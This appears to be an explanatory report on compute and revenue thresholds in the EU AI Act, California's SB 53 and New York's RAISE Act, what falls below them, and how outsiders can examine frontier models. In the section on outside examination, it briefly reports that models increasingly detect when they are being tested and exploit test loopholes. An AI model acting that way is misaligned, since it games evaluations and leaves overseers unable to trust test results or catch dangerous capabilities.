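The objection has some force because testing is a fixed cost. If the tests cost $10 million per model, the expense would be negligible for Anthropic, but Moonshot AI would spend more on them than on the final training run for Kimi K2.5, which cost an estimated $9 million. This is a reason to worry about who designs the tests, though not a good reason to exempt a dangerous model.

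### How laws use cost as a filter

Lawmakers have tried to spare small developers by regulating only models that take a lot of computation to train. The table shows the main tests as of early December 2026. The last column uses the usual formula, with 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

| Law | Training computation | Company revenue | Status | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
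| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | No test | In force | $16 million |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | In force | $160 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $160 million |

Official cost estimates are somewhat higher. The European Commission has estimated that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. According to a statement in support of SB 53, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, companies training at 10²⁶ FLOP spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

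The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that EU law presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that its model is less capable. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-weight models are not exempt from these duties.

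California's SB 53 requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Brookings, an American think tank, estimates that about five to eight companies are large enough to fall under SB 53.

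New York amended its law in March 2026 to align it with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some differences remain. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and requires large developers to register with a new state office and share the cost of running it.

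The largest AI developers face much higher maximum fines in Europe than in New York or California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is also California's limit per violation. The European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover since August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned money at a rate of $68 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. For a company with those annual earnings, the maximum European fine would be about $2 billion.

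Congress could still replace the state laws. A Senate draft from September 2026 would override them, give AI companies a duty of care to the public, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### Why more models will pass the thresholds

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts that more than 200 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. It identifies Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model to pass it. Brookings writes that no model had reached this level, which is probably a mistake.

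1. It projects the largest training run of each year from the money invested in the chips, their performance per dollar and the length of the run.
2. It assumes that other runs are spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many are close to it.
3. It projects how many notable models developers will release each year.
4. It draws that number of models at random from the projected distribution and counts those above the threshold.

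Epoch AI ran this analysis for three scenarios. In the table, a model is "near the largest" if its training takes more than a tenth as much computation as the largest run.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, near the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
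| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Even in the conservative scenario, with only three models near the largest each year, 61 models pass the threshold, because it is fixed while the largest training runs keep growing. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. About 18 months after a model sets the record, its training computation is less than a tenth of the new record, so it is no longer in the leading group but still legally counts as a frontier model. Reaching the threshold also gets cheaper. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that costs $160 million now will cost about $48 million in three years.

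The forecast counts models, not companies, so a few developers could build many of them. It counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A regulator that counted such versions separately would have more models to examine.

The median figures now look rather high for the near term. At a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, the largest run would have grown almost sixfold in the 14 months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, but the largest known run less than doubled. The count is also hard to check because figures are missing for many of the newest models.

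The problem is more urgent in Europe because its threshold is ten times lower. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to raising the threshold. France and Germany had been asking for a higher one since at least summer 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

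### What falls below the thresholds

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models to examine, but it would also exempt more models that are cheap and highly capable. Epoch AI's estimates of training computation show that some of these models are already exempt.

| Model | Training FLOP | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California and New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
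| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index but is below both thresholds. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, GPT-5 was itself below the American threshold when it was released as OpenAI's best model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were also below it, according to the company, even though some set benchmark records. This presumably means Anthropic has trained at least one model large enough to bring the company under SB 53, but the law's duties to publish risk assessments cover only its models above the threshold.

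Distillation is one reason a model that is cheap to train can still be capable. The RAISE Act as introduced in the New York State Senate covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the amended text doesn't. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation either. A developer could therefore train a very large model, keep it private and sell a smaller one that learned from it, without having to count the large model's computation toward the small one's total.

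The training thresholds also leave out inference, the computing a model uses while it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power at inference. SB 53 and the RAISE Act capture part of this work because they count the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold. But if a developer gives a finished model a hundred times as much computing per answer, the model may become much more capable without any change in its legal status.

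Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Kimi K2.5, a third would cost about $3 million. Post-training can improve a model a lot for far less. DeepSeek reported that post-training used only 0.2% of V3's chip-hours.

The revenue test fails in a different way, because new companies can fund training with investors' money. Reflection AI, for example, rents enough computing from SpaceX to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP within a few months. If it trained such a model before its revenue reached $500 million, neither state would require it to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 would have covered it because, according to Mondaq, that version applied to companies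 that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold seems the best remedy so far, because designation depends on what a model can do. But using that power requires good tests and people to run them, whereas a computation threshold lets developers know before training whether the law will apply. California's legislators expected some of these problems. SB 53 says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks, and it requires a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

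### What outsiders can examine

In most sciences, researchers can check an important result by repeating the experiment. Almost nobody can do that with a frontier model, because the final training run alone can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and developers publish too little about their data and methods for anyone to copy the work exactly. Researchers can study open-weight models closely, but the best ones are usually several months behind the frontier.

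Outsiders therefore mostly test finished models, and Bengio and colleagues warn that these tests have become less reliable. Models now more often detect that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the test, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier models, but most such efforts were still voluntary.

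Legally required disclosure helps only if someone can check it. California's SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to do so, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish, and the incident reports they send to the state are exempt from its public records law.

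The European Commission can demand access to the models themselves, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is roughly one person per model if tens of models pass the EU threshold. The law may also cover models that a company keeps for its own use (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*), which matters because the most capable model at any moment may be one that nobody outside the developer can use.

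Anthropic has promised to go further than the law requires by accepting embedded evaluators, teams from other organisations who would have desks, badges and company laptops at Anthropic and nearly the same access as its own risk staff. They would be free to publish what they find. Unlike someone testing the public version of a model, they could examine it during training and see how the company uses it internally. But a company can withdraw voluntary access if the findings become embarrassing or a competitor gets ahead.

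Embedded evaluation is much more practical when there are few developers. Five companies would need only five teams of evaluators, even if they trained hundreds of models above the legal thresholds. Embedded evaluation would do little about the open-weight models that follow a few months later, because these have more developers, many of them in China.

An international body could in principle cover both groups. Finland and Norway are leading an initiative to create one that would monitor AI safety, with support from 20 other countries and the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The US government opposes international regulation of AI, and without its cooperation the body would probably have to rely on the leading developers' goodwill or the EU's powers to gain access to their models.
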